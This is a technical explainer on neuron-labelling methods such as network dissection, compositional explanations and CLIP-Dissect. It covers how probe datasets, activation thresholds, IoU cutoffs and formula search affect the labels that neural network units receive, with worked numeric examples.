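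| Unit (counting from 1) | With ADE20K | With Pascal | Mu and Andreas's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counter | bottle | bars and surfaces |
| 4 | seat | television | screens |
| 22 | bookcase | bus | bookcases and fire stations |

Bottles stand on bars, so the first disagreement is probably about which of two neighbouring things to name. The second unit responds to screens, and the label *seat* probably comes from the auditoriums where they hang. Mu and Andreas classed only the third unit as polysemantic. It scores 0.0 for both *bus* on ADE20K and *bookcase* on Pascal, so Ramaswamy and colleagues' test did not detect it. Three units are too few to estimate how often each cause applies, but polysemanticity remains a possible cause.

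Another disagreement may arise because the vocabulary lacks a name for what the unit detects. Unit 104 is labeled *cradle* with ADE20K and *bus* with Pascal, which are two of the three concepts in the vertical-rails formula. If this is the vertical-rails unit, both labels stand in for the same pattern.

A fairer test would pool the two sets of images, set one activation threshold for all of them, and merge the synonyms. It would then measure the share of horse pixels and the share of pool-table pixels on which the unit fires. Rare concepts would not be at a disadvantage, because each share is calculated only over that concept's own pixels.

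Ramaswamy and colleagues have other evidence that the choice of images matters, and it does not depend on rare concepts or mismatched names. For each of 32 concepts that are fairly common in both ADE20K and Pascal, they trained one classifier on each dataset to detect the concept from the network's activations. Each classifier is a list of weights, one per unit. The classifiers worked reasonably well, but the two lists for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Classifiers with different weights can sometimes detect the same concept, so this probably overstates the disagreement.

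### Concepts that are hard to learn

A label is also doubtful if the network is unlikely to have learned the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect Broden concepts from the features of a ResNet-18. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the concept above images that don't, corrected for how common the concept is. The median concept scored 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the median scene class in Places365.

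They then looked at a method that explains a scene prediction as a weighted sum of concepts. It explained *bathroom*, which scores 43.3%, using concepts that all score lower: toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%), countertops (12.6%), bathtubs (11.1%) and screen doors (9.6%). It would be odd for a network to recognise bathrooms by first recognising screen doors if screen doors are much harder to recognise. The researchers conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, though they add that this does not guarantee a correct explanation.

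The comparison is not quite fair because the scene network learned its 365 classes from 1.6 million photographs, while some concept classifiers had only slightly more than 10 positive examples and could not adjust their input features. A concept may therefore score low because Broden has few pictures of it, or because it is small in them. A low score is a reason to check a label by eye, but probably not to discard it automatically.

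### Slightly altered images

Even adding faint noise to the same images can change the labels. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) reports that, for a VGG-16 trained on Places365, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed more than 17% of the network dissection labels in the last convolutional layer. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that standard deviation is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Labels in higher layers changed more easily than those in lower layers.

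Deliberate changes did much more damage. The researchers could change more than 80% of the labels in higher layers by corrupting fewer than 10% of the probe images. They point out that someone could tamper with a probe dataset as it is sent over a network, and that transmission can also add noise naturally.

A unit's label can change without the unit looking very different, because two concepts can be nearly tied, as *river* and *water* were in the earlier example. The 17% therefore includes both near ties and real changes of meaning.

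### Concept hierarchies and free text

Combining existing concepts can provide more concepts without more annotation. Massidda and Bacciu (2023) use an ontology, a structured list of which concepts are kinds of others. According to *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, their approach can infer from a *cat* label that the same pixels also show an *animal*.

Suppose cats and dogs each cover 300 pixels and a unit fires on 200 pixels of each and nowhere else. Its IoU is 200/500, or 0.4, for either one. If cats and dogs are the only animals in the images, its IoU for *animal* is 400/600, or 0.67, so *animal* describes the unit better.

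This only works from specific concepts to general ones, since knowing that some pixels show a bird does not reveal the species. It also depends on the ontology, which may be incomplete. For example, WordNet, a widely used database of English words, could not unify *cushion* and *pillow*. A hierarchy of things also cannot group cots, buses and fire escapes by their vertical rails, because they are not kinds of rail.

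Other methods describe units without needing outlines. MILAN, a model trained on people's descriptions of image regions, writes a phrase for the regions where a unit is most active. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations across many unlabelled images with CLIP's scores for each word on a long list, and picks the word whose scores have the most similar pattern.

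CLIP-Dissect works with whole images, so it does not measure whether a unit fires on the object it is named after. A unit for wheels and a unit for car doors would both be active in pictures of cars, and both might get the label *car*. MILAN uses the active regions, but its phrases seem to be less stable than network dissection labels. The noise that changed over 17% of the labels in VGG-16 changed over 40% of MILAN's descriptions. Part of this gap may come from small changes of wording, since there are many more ways to phrase a description than to pick a concept from a fixed list.

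### Open-vocabulary segmentation

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* still uses outlines but generates them with a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary text. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel to the one that fits best. The rest of the method is unchanged.

Each pixel gets only one concept from a list, so a pixel labelled *sparrow* can't also be labelled *bird* if both are in the same list. The user can avoid such conflicts by putting species, body parts and colours in separate lists. The model then segments the images once per list, and a formula may combine concepts from all of them.

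To test whether model-made masks change the explanations, the researchers ran the method on ADE20K, which also has human masks. They split each unit's activations into five ranges and explained each range separately. From the lowest range to the highest, the explanations from model-made masks shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels with the explanations from human masks.

The high agreement in the lowest range is not very informative, because the search often falls back on a default formula when activations match nothing in particular. Agreement is worst in the highest range, the closest to what network dissection normally labels. But the average IoU there is 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones, a small difference given how much scores vary between units.

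Some of the disagreements are harmless. One unit was labeled *CD player* with human masks and *video player* with the model's masks, probably for the same kind of object. Others are errors, such as the segmentation model mistaking vertical tanks for arcade machines. The researchers found that 4% of concepts could be merged through WordNet, and another 8% appeared together in more than 75% of the images concerned. But 19% appeared together rarely or never, so they are probably not different names for the same thing.

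### A bird network and its pool tables

The method is most useful when no suitable human-drawn masks exist. The researchers tested it on a ResNet-50 that classifies birds from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Labelling this network with human masks requires another dataset, so they also labelled its 2,048 units with ADE20K. In the highest activation range, the best-matching concepts included *pool table*, with an IoU of 0.328, and *car*, with 0.22.

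These scores are far above the usual cutoff, and the labels may be correct in the sense that the units do fire on pool tables. But CUB contains no pool tables, so we learn very little from the labels about how the network tells birds apart. *Pool table* seems to be a common stand-in more generally, as it was also the most frequent single label in Mu and Andreas's scene network, where 15 units had it.

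The average IoU in the highest range was 0.077 with bird photographs and a vocabulary of species, colours and parts, compared with 0.052 for human masks on ADE20K. A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary scored 0.029 and tended to produce labels such as *bird* and *animal*, which are true of every picture in the bird dataset.

One hundred people then rated how many of the concepts in the explanations appeared in the active regions (aligned), how many had the right level of detail (precise) and how many would help with the network's task (relevant). The scale ran from 1 (none of the concepts) to 5 (all of them).

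| Network and source of masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human masks | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed-vocabulary model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open-vocabulary model | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human masks on ADE20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed-vocabulary model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open-vocabulary model | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

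The large difference is in relevance for the bird network, partly because the researchers had tailored the open vocabulary to birds, while the ADE20K vocabulary has no bird species. For the scene network, where both methods used the same concepts, the open-vocabulary explanations were only slightly more relevant than those from human masks. The fixed-vocabulary model got the best alignment score for birds, probably because the general label *bird* fits any picture of a bird.

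### Adding a missing concept

An open vocabulary also lets the user add missing concepts. For unit 1 of the scene network, the first explanation consisted of *trade name* and its synonyms *brand name*, *brand* and *marque*, with an IoU of 0.093. The pictures suggested shops and shop windows, which were missing from the list. After the researchers added them, the explanation included the new concepts and its IoU rose. Mu and Andreas, who used a larger vocabulary, had already given the label *shop window* to unit 1 of what is probably the same network.

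The researchers argue that this keeps explanations faithful, because the user changes only the vocabulary. If a new concept matches the unit badly, the search won't select it. This is mostly right, but adding a concept can also take pixels away from other concepts on the same list and so change their scores. A user who tries fifty additions and keeps whichever raise the IoU will also find some that fit by luck. Scoring the new explanation on images not used to choose it would guard against this.

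Vertical rails are still a problem. A user can type the words, but the segmentation model has to find the rails, and the researchers say current models do not yet support visual patterns well.

### Rules for choosing a vocabulary

1. Start with images that resemble the network's training data. If the choice is between several datasets, retrain the final layer on each and see which one best reproduces the network's predictions.
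2. Count the pixels of every concept before scoring any units. Report which concepts are too rare or too common to pass the cutoff, so that readers do not take their absence from the results as a finding.
3. Merge synonyms across datasets, and check that a name exists in both before comparing scores for it.
4. Include general and specific names, such as *animal* and *sparrow*, and add patterns such as rails and stripes where masks for them are available.
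5. Keep some concepts that the task should not need. A bird classifier might rely on branches, water or a photographer's watermark, and a list of species and feathers would hide this. The cure for irrelevant pool tables is to use bird photographs, not to allow only bird words.
6. Look at the active regions that the label does not cover. If they share something that has no name in the vocabulary, add it and score the unit again on fresh images.
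7. Repeat the labelling with a second set of suitable images, or with slight noise, and mark the labels that change.

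## Choosing the activation threshold and the score cutoff

Much of the later work has kept the activation threshold and score cutoff that Bau and colleagues used in 2017, which were the top 0.5% of activations and an IoU of 0.04. Raising the cutoff only shortens the list of labels, while moving the activation threshold can change a unit's label.

### What a score of 0.05 can mean

The relative sizes of the two masks put a ceiling on IoU, as the section on rare and common concepts explained. If the neuron mask covers a share a of all pixels and the concept mask covers a share p, the ceiling is

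```
highest possible IoU  =  min(a, p) / max(a, p)
```

There is also a score that a unit gets for nothing. If its active pixels were scattered at random, a share p of them would land on the concept anyway. The overlap would be a × p, which gives

```
IoU by chance  =  ap / (a + p − ap)
```

When a = 0.5%, the two formulas give the values below. The last column shows how many of the unit's active pixels must lie on the concept for the score to reach 0.04.

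| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Active pixels needed on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.0040 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% |

Very different units can therefore have the same score. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that scores 0.05 on it has the highest possible score, because every one of its active pixels lies on the concept. A unit with the same score on a concept covering 0.5% of the pixels has fewer than a tenth of its active pixels on the concept.

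These figures need correcting because Bau and colleagues set the threshold on all images but compute each score only on images labelled in the concept's category, where a may not be 0.5%. Texture photographs make up roughly a tenth of Broden. If half of a unit's active pixels fall in them, the unit fires on 2.5% of the pixels there and on about 0.3% elsewhere. An average texture covers about 2% of the pixels in texture photographs, so its score for this unit can reach 0.8, compared with 0.25 if a were 0.5%. The largest object that can pass the cutoff covers about 7% of the pixels, instead of 12.5%. Finding the true limits requires measuring a separately for each category.

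### Is 0.04 too low?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%. It adds that only a small fraction of units pass the cutoff in ResNet, the network that Bau and colleagues rank as most interpretable.

The chance formula partly answers this. Chance IoU cannot exceed a, so with the usual activation threshold it stays below 0.005 for any concept that doesn't cover every pixel. A score of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times what random firing would give on average. The remark about ResNet also seems too harsh, since the 858 object detectors in the last layer of the ImageNet version are 42% of that layer's 2,048 units. The fraction is small only if each concept is counted once, however many units match it.

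But no one explained the choice of number. A score eight times above chance for one concept is less impressive when the algorithm picks the best of 1,197 concepts. Real neuron masks are also blobs, which overlap with a rare object either a lot or not at all, so lucky matches are more common than with scattered pixels. A better control would pair each neuron mask with the concept masks of a different, randomly chosen image, find the best label again, and set the cutoff at the score that only one unit in twenty exceeds. This cutoff would suit the dataset and vocabulary.

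Researchers have instead used the 0.04 cutoff in different settings. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies it to chest X-rays, with boxes around eight kinds of abnormality as concepts, and also keeps the 0.5% activation threshold. The paper argues that the cutoff affects how many detectors a network has, but that what matters is the comparison between networks. This is reasonable as long as all the networks are tested on the same images, but it gives no reason to think that 0.04 means the same for lung abnormalities as for everyday objects such as lamps.

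### What "insensitive to the threshold" covers

Bau and colleagues make a similar defence in the 2017 paper, where they call their qualitative results "insensitive to the IoU threshold". They mean that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors, but the ranking of the networks remains stable.

In the AlexNet list above, raising the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.06 would cut the number of detectors from 102 of 256 units to about 42. The 40% figure at the lower cutoff therefore depends mostly on the choice of cutoff. Saying that one network has more detectors than another is safer, but even that ranking could change at a higher cutoff, because a network with many units just above 0.04 could fall behind one with fewer but stronger matches.

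The claim applies only to the score cutoff, not to the activation threshold. The algorithm applies the cutoff after choosing the highest-scoring label, so changing the cutoff can add or remove a unit labelled *horse* from the list but can't change its label. The algorithm applies the activation threshold before scoring, so changing it changes the neuron mask and therefore every score.

In the journal version of the work, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of activations that count as firing from 0.25% to 4% for AlexNet's conv5. Below 0.5%, the method identified fewer objects. Above 0.5%, more and more units got labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both got the label *brown*.

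An invented horse unit shows how this can happen. Suppose horses cover 0.4% of the pixels and brown covers 8%.

| Share of pixels that count as firing | Active pixels on horses | Active pixels on brown | IoU for horse | IoU for brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 80% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 4% | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the unit fires on every horse pixel in the dataset, up from half in the first row. Its IoU for *horse* still falls by almost two thirds, because the neuron mask is now ten times as large as all the horses together. The highest IoU the unit could reach for *brown* rises from 0.06 to 0.5.

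Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because it brings out fine-grained selectivity, which is a good reason if one wants to know what activates a unit most strongly. But *brown* isn't wrong either, since the unit responds to brown things at moderate strength. With the looser 1% threshold that Bau and colleagues used in 2020, a concept can pass only if it covers between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels, and the guaranteed margin over chance falls from eight times to four.

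### A separate threshold for every concept

The threshold can also depend on the concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied networks that generate images and tuned the threshold for each pair of unit and concept. They picked the value that maximises the information quality ratio, which is the information the two masks share divided by the total information in both. The ratio is 0 if the masks are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. They chose the threshold on a separate set of images to avoid rewarding chance fits.

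Tuning the threshold removes the ceiling on the score. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and a unit's highest activations all lie on it, the fixed threshold allows a score of at most 0.05. A tuned threshold can expand the mask to 10% of the pixels, raising the maximum possible score to 1. In the paper's examples, a unit in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

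The drawback is that "firing" no longer has one meaning for a unit. Its score for *table* may be based on the top 8% of its activations and its score for *lamp* on the top 0.3%, so we can't tell from the winning label what the unit responds to at any given strength. In 2020 the group returned to using a fixed share of activations, which at least made the labels easier to interpret.

### Explaining the middle and low activations

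A single threshold discards every activation below it. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that this gives only a partial view of a unit. They tested how the threshold affects the formulas for 100 units by gradually widening the range from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, then doing the same from the bottom. As the range widened, colours appeared more often in the formulas and objects less often.

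The researchers don't think that mask size alone explains this, partly because colours and objects have similar average areas but behave in opposite ways. This reason seems weak, because frequency also matters, and the average colour appears in about 120 times as many Broden images as the average object. Their other reason, which is stronger, is that ranges of equal size taken from the top and bottom produce different mixtures of labels. Two masks of the same size have the same ceilings and chance scores, so the difference must come from where the unit fires.

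They therefore split each unit's activations into five ranges and search for a separate formula of up to three concepts in each. They make the split with k-means, which starts with five centre values, assigns every non-zero activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until the centres stop moving. For single numbers this produces five consecutive bands. The researchers preferred k-means to bands with equal numbers of activations, which could split a unit's activations on cars between bands and leave no band that matches *car* well. With 10 or 15 bands, many labels repeated, and fewer than about 30% were new.

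The table compares two networks trained on Places365. ResNet-18's last layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the lowest range lies just above zero. The DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU, so its values can be negative and zero falls in the middle range. "Default labels" are formulas, such as *black OR blue OR grey*, that came up repeatedly for different units.

| Range | ResNet-18, mean IoU | ResNet-18, default labels | DenseNet-161, mean IoU | DenseNet-161, default labels |
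|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* found the same decline for all 512 units of a ResNet-18. With human masks, the score fell from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest.

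### Why the worst explanations score best

In the ResNet column, formulas score three times as high on a unit's faintest responses as on its strongest, but a control experiment shows that they don't describe the faintest responses better. La Rosa and colleagues ran the procedure on untrained networks and found the same kind of default label in all five ranges. A formula that fits random activations equally well is no evidence that a unit recognises black, blue or grey things.

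The chance formula explains the high scores. Suppose the lowest range covers a third of all pixels and *black OR blue OR grey* covers half. If the two are independent, they overlap on a sixth of the pixels and their union covers two thirds, so the IoU is 0.25. The measured average was 0.27. Two other published averages are also close to chance. 54% of the active pixels lie inside the label, compared with 50% by chance, and the unit is active on 34% of the label's pixels, compared with 33% by chance. The real mask sizes may differ from these round numbers, but a score of 0.27 doesn't require any relation between unit and label.

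The same formula shows why the search returns unions of colours. For a random neuron mask of fixed size, chance IoU rises with the size of the concept mask, so the search picks whichever combination of up to three concepts covers the most pixels. That combination depends on the vocabulary. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, the default was *building* with human masks and *person* with masks from a segmentation model. Neither is a colour, which probably also explains why the lowest range scored only 0.219 in that paper.

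In DenseNet, the high IoU scores and the default labels both occur in the activation ranges around zero, rather than in the lowest ranges. If the lowest activations were easier to describe, they would have the highest IoU in this network too.

La Rosa and colleagues call ranges with default labels unspecialised, and suggest that the units either recognise nothing specific there or deliberately ignore their input. This goes a little beyond the evidence. A default label is best read as "no result", because scoring by IoU could hardly have found anything specific in those ranges. If a range covers a third of the pixels, a concept has to cover at least 8% of them to score 0.25, even if the unit tracks it perfectly. Lamps and dogs cover too few pixels to be chosen as the label.

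There is also some evidence that low activations matter to the network. When the researchers masked the activations in the lowest range, the network changed 9.7% of its predictions, compared with 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four ranges and 12.9% for the usual top 0.5%. These results show that a name based on the top 0.5% leaves out activations that the network uses, but they can't be used to rank the ranges by importance, because the ranges differ in the number and strength of their activations.

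### Do labels get more specific as activation rises?

In the ReLU networks, La Rosa and colleagues observed what they call progressive specialisation. Low activations tend to match general things such as buildings and sky, and higher ones match more complex objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation increases. The pattern also appears within a single image, where lower activations often surround the object that the highest ones cover.

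Two side effects of the method would produce some of this on their own. First, higher ranges usually cover fewer pixels, and smaller neuron masks favour smaller concepts, which tend to be more specific. Second, labels for surrounding regions could come from enlarging the activation map. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 at one position on a car and 0 at every neighbouring position. Interpolation fills in the values between 10 and 0, so the enlarged map has a ring of low activations around the car, often on road or sky. The low range then gets a label like *road*, although the unit never produced a low activation there.

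Unit 455 is still fairly good evidence, because mask size explains why its labels become narrower but not why they all relate to streets. Other units match unrelated subjects. Unit 368, for example, matches windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. By the researchers' rough count, about 85% of units fire for unrelated concepts once all ranges are included.

A fairer test would label each range using the same number of pixels, taken only from places where the coarse map itself has a value in that range. If the labels still became more specific, neither mask size nor interpolation could be the reason.

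### Ranges in language models

Similar work on language models starts from the concept and looks for the range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, fed texts with known topics or sentiments to four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. For each neuron and concept they computed the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and assigned the concept the range

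```
mean − τ × standard deviation   to   mean + τ × standard deviation
```

where τ sets how wide the range is. The activations for each concept roughly followed a bell curve, and for the neurons most strongly tied to a concept the curves had different centres and overlapped little. One Llama neuron took middling values on technology news. Its higher values came with technology stories that shade into business, such as subscription plans, and its lower ones with texts that mix in sports or world news.

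Haider and colleagues suppressed a concept by changing a neuron only when its value fell in that concept's range. Compared with silencing the whole neuron, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by 14 on Llama. Changing fewer values would reduce side effects anyway, so the result is interesting mainly because the narrower intervention still suppressed its target. The ranges are also less distinct than the paper's title suggests. Haider and colleagues found that they overlap more in neurons with weaker ties to a concept, and overlap substantially in early layers.

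Their approach would also suit image units. The mean and spread of a unit's activations on horse pixels don't depend on how many horses the dataset contains, so scores would not be capped for rare concepts or inflated for large ones. One would still need to compare activations on horse pixels with those on all other pixels, since a range that fits horses may fit cows equally well.

Most recent work hasn't adopted ranges. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* groups image patches by appearance but takes them only from a unit's highest activations, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, split a language neuron's activations by meaning rather than by value. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, use the top 0.5% in their main experiments and still treat a unit with an IoU below 0.04 as not interpretable. They also note that for such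 units, and for those with default labels, many formulas score almost the same, which makes an exhaustive search for the best one much slower. If a label scores only slightly higher than hundreds of unrelated formulas, that is a reason to distrust it.

### What to report beside a label

For the invented horse unit, a useful entry would look like this:

```
Firing range   Label    IoU    Ceiling   Chance
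top 0.5%       horse    0.29    0.80     0.002
               brown    0.05    0.06     0.005
top 4%         brown    0.20    0.50     0.027
               horse    0.10    0.10     0.004
```

Ceilings and chance scores should use pixel shares measured on the same images as the score they accompany. A label for a low or middle activation range should appear with the label that an untrained copy of the network gets for the same range. If the two match, the entry should be marked "default" instead of given a concept name. For a whole layer, it is enough to report the number of detectors at several cutoffs, such as 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10, along with the number of units that pass when the masks come from mismatched images.

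## Searching for a formula with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas's method can give the unit in the river and water example a label that includes both names. But combining concepts increases the number of possible labels from about a thousand to billions, so researchers need a way to find a good label without scoring them all.

### What counts as a formula

Mu and Andreas count every concept in the vocabulary as a formula, along with anything built by applying AND, OR or NOT to existing formulas. The operators work pixel by pixel. *Bed AND white* covers the pixels with both annotations, while *bed OR white* covers those with at least one. The result is also a mask, so its IoU with the neuron mask is defined as before.

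These rules allow infinitely many formulas. In practice, researchers set a maximum length, use each concept at most once, and build the formula by adding one concept at a time. For example, *pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)*, the label of four units in Mu and Andreas's scene network, can be built by starting with *bed*, adding *AND bedroom*, and then adding *OR pillow*.

Some formulas can't be built by adding one concept at a time from left to right. A unit that fires on red beds and blue cars needs *(bed AND red) OR (car AND blue)*. The search can reach *(bed AND red) OR car*, but adding *AND blue* next would require the beds to be blue as well. La Rosa and Gilpin think that describing units with several parallel relationships will probably require longer formulas and dropping the left-to-right rule. This matters for polysemantic units because a search that can't build the right formula still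 returns the best one it can build.

For image units, NOT appears only in the combination AND NOT, because on its own it would be nearly useless. If horses cover 0.4% of the pixels, *NOT horse* covers 99.6%, and a neuron mask that covers 0.5% can't have an IoU above about 0.005 with it. *River OR NOT horse* has the same problem. Adding *AND NOT horse* to *river* can only shrink the mask.

### The river and water example, continued

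As before, the unit fires on 1,000 pixels, including 250 of the 800 *river* pixels and 400 of the 2,000 *water* pixels. If no pixel has both names, *river OR water* covers 2,800 pixels, including 650 of the firing ones. The union of the formula's pixels and the firing pixels has 1,000 + 2,800 − 650 = 3,150 pixels, so the IoU is 650/3,150, or 0.206.

Suppose 1,200 of those 2,800 pixels are blue and the unit fires on only 50 of the blue ones. Excluding blue leaves 1,600 labelled pixels, and the unit fires on 600 of them.

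| Formula | Labelled pixels | Firing pixels it covers | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 800 | 250 | 1,550 | 0.161 |
| river OR water | 2,800 | 650 | 3,150 | 0.206 |
| (river OR water) AND NOT blue | 1,600 | 600 | 2,000 | 0.300 |

The pixel counts are invented, but Mu and Andreas did find this formula for unit 483 of their scene network. *Blue* may also cover every sky in the dataset, but this doesn't change the score, because AND NOT can only remove pixels that the formula already covers.

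### When an operator raises the score

Let I be the number of firing pixels that the formula covers and U the number of pixels in the union, so that the IoU is I/U. Adding a concept with OR brings in i new firing pixels and e new non-firing ones. The new firing pixels were already in the union because they belong to the neuron mask, so only e increases the denominator:

```
new IoU  =  (I + i) / (U + e)

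(I + i) / (U + e)  >  I / U
        U × i      >  I × e
        i / e      >  I / U
```

OR therefore raises the IoU exactly when the ratio of new firing to new non-firing pixels is higher than the current IoU. For *water*, the ratio is 400/1,600, or 0.25, above *river*'s IoU of 0.161.

AND NOT removes pixels instead. If it removes i firing and e non-firing pixels, the new IoU is (I − i)/(U − e), so removing pixels helps exactly when i/e is lower than the current IoU. The blue pixels have a ratio of 50/1,150, or 0.043, which is below the current IoU of 0.206, so removing them helps. The same condition applies to AND, which removes the pixels outside the added concept.

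When the score is low, adding a concept with OR can easily raise it. At an IoU of 0.05, the score rises if the addition brings in more than one firing pixel for every twenty non-firing ones, so a concept can enter the formula even if the unit fires on only about 5% of the concept's pixels. This is still some evidence of a connection, since with the usual activation threshold a unit fires on only one pixel in 200 overall. But a vocabulary of a thousand concepts will usually contain several that pass this test.

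As the IoU rises, it becomes harder to improve by adding concepts and easier to improve by removing pixels. At 0.30, a new concept raises the IoU only if it adds more than three firing pixels for every ten non-firing ones, while an exclusion can remove two firing pixels for every ten non-firing ones and still raise it. Most units score closer to 0.05 than to 0.30, so OR should be the most common operator in their formulas. La Rosa and colleagues did find that OR joins most of them.

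### Beam search

Mu and Andreas look for a good formula with beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates, called the beam, at each length. They keep ten. Their vocabulary has 1,105 concepts, so the search for a three-concept formula works roughly as follows:

1. Score every concept on its own, as network dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these ten to every other concept with OR, AND and AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 two-concept formulas. Score them and keep the ten best.
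3. Extend those ten in the same way, score another 33,000 or so, and choose the best formula.

Each further concept adds another 33,000 formulas to score. Mu and Andreas use formulas of up to ten concepts for most of their analysis, while later work usually stops at three.

The search works well when every part of the best formula scores well on its own. It can fail when a combination is much better than its parts. Imagine a unit that fires on 1,000 pixels, mostly on dining tables:

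| Formula | Labelled pixels | Firing pixels it covers | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 8,000 | 300 | 0.034 |
| dining room | 12,000 | 300 | 0.024 |
| table AND dining room | 900 | 250 | 0.152 |

If ten other concepts score above 0.034, neither *table* nor *dining room* enters the beam, so the search never scores their combination, even though its IoU is more than four times as high. This is less of a problem for OR, because a concept that is useful in a union usually overlaps the neuron mask reasonably well by itself.

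### Why not score every formula?

La Rosa and Gilpin give the number of left-to-right formulas with up to n concepts. With V concepts in the vocabulary and three operators, it is

```
V  +  3 × V(V − 1)  +  9 × V(V − 1)(V − 2)  +  ...
```

With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Many are duplicates, such as *river OR water* and *water OR river*, but removing them still leaves too many to search. Each additional concept multiplies the total by about 3,300, so for up to ten concepts it is around 5 × 10³⁴.

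Scoring a formula also requires comparing masks pixel by pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring all formulas of three concepts takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is about 23,000 operations per formula, which seems to cover the pixels of only one small image. A whole probe dataset would therefore need thousands of times more.

They also estimate that trying every formula would take about 400 million hours per unit, at 0.005 seconds per formula. This appears to count each of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations as a formula. At the same speed, 12 billion formulas would take about 17,000 hours, or nearly two years. But that speed is optimistic, since ordinary beam search took about 0.11 seconds per formula in their own tests on Broden. At that rate, one unit would take roughly 42 years. Trying every formula is impractical in either case, because a layer can have hundreds of units.

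### Skipping formulas that cannot win

A search can avoid most of this work by first calculating an upper bound, a number that a formula's IoU cannot exceed. If the bound is lower than a score the search has already found, the formula can't be the best one, so the search doesn't need to build its mask. The bound has to be much faster to calculate than the IoU, and it must never be too low, or the search could discard the best formula.

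La Rosa and colleagues introduced such a bound for beam search, called MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic). For each image, it uses the size of each concept mask, the number of firing pixels in that mask, the smallest rectangle that encloses the concept, and the largest rectangle that fits inside it.

In one image, say, a unit fires on 100 pixels. *Bed* covers 300 pixels, 60 of them firing, and *lamp* covers 50 pixels, 30 of them firing. The formula *bed OR lamp* can't cover more than 60 + 30 = 90 firing pixels. Its mask can't be smaller than 300 pixels, the size of the larger concept. The IoU for this image is therefore at most

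```
90 / (100 + 300 − 90)  =  0.29
```

The rectangles can lower this bound. If the rectangles around the bed and the lamp don't touch, the masks can't share any pixels, so the combined mask must have 350 pixels and the bound falls to 90/360, or 0.25. For a whole dataset, MMESH adds up the largest possible overlaps and the smallest possible masks over all images before dividing.

For AND, the overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two separate overlaps, which is 30 pixels here. For AND NOT, it can't exceed either the overlap of the formula so far or the number of firing pixels outside the excluded concept.

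The search ranks the candidates by their bounds and computes exact scores from the top down. Once it has enough exact scores to fill the beam, it can stop as soon as the next bound is lower than all of them. La Rosa and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helps, using 100 units:

| Information in the bound | Formulas scored exactly per unit |
|---|---|
| No bound | 39,656 |
| Sizes of the concept masks | 23,602 |
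| Also the overlap of each concept with the unit | 5,990 |
| Also the rectangles (MMESH) | 129 |

The time per unit fell from over 60 minutes to under 2. This is a smaller reduction than the drop in exact scores from 39,656 to 129, because the search still calculates a bound for every candidate. The standard deviation for MMESH is 712, more than five times the average, so a few units must need far more than 129 exact scores, and most units probably need fewer.

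MMESH returns the same formula as ordinary beam search with the same beam, so it is safe to use instead. But it can't recover a formula such as *table AND dining room* if neither part enters the beam.

### A search that guarantees the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin's search, released in November 2025 (paper revised in May 2026), finds the highest-scoring of all left-to-right formulas up to the chosen length. It also uses upper bounds, but each one covers every formula that could extend a partial formula. The search discards a partial formula and all its extensions if even the most favourable extension can't beat a score that another partial formula is sure to reach.

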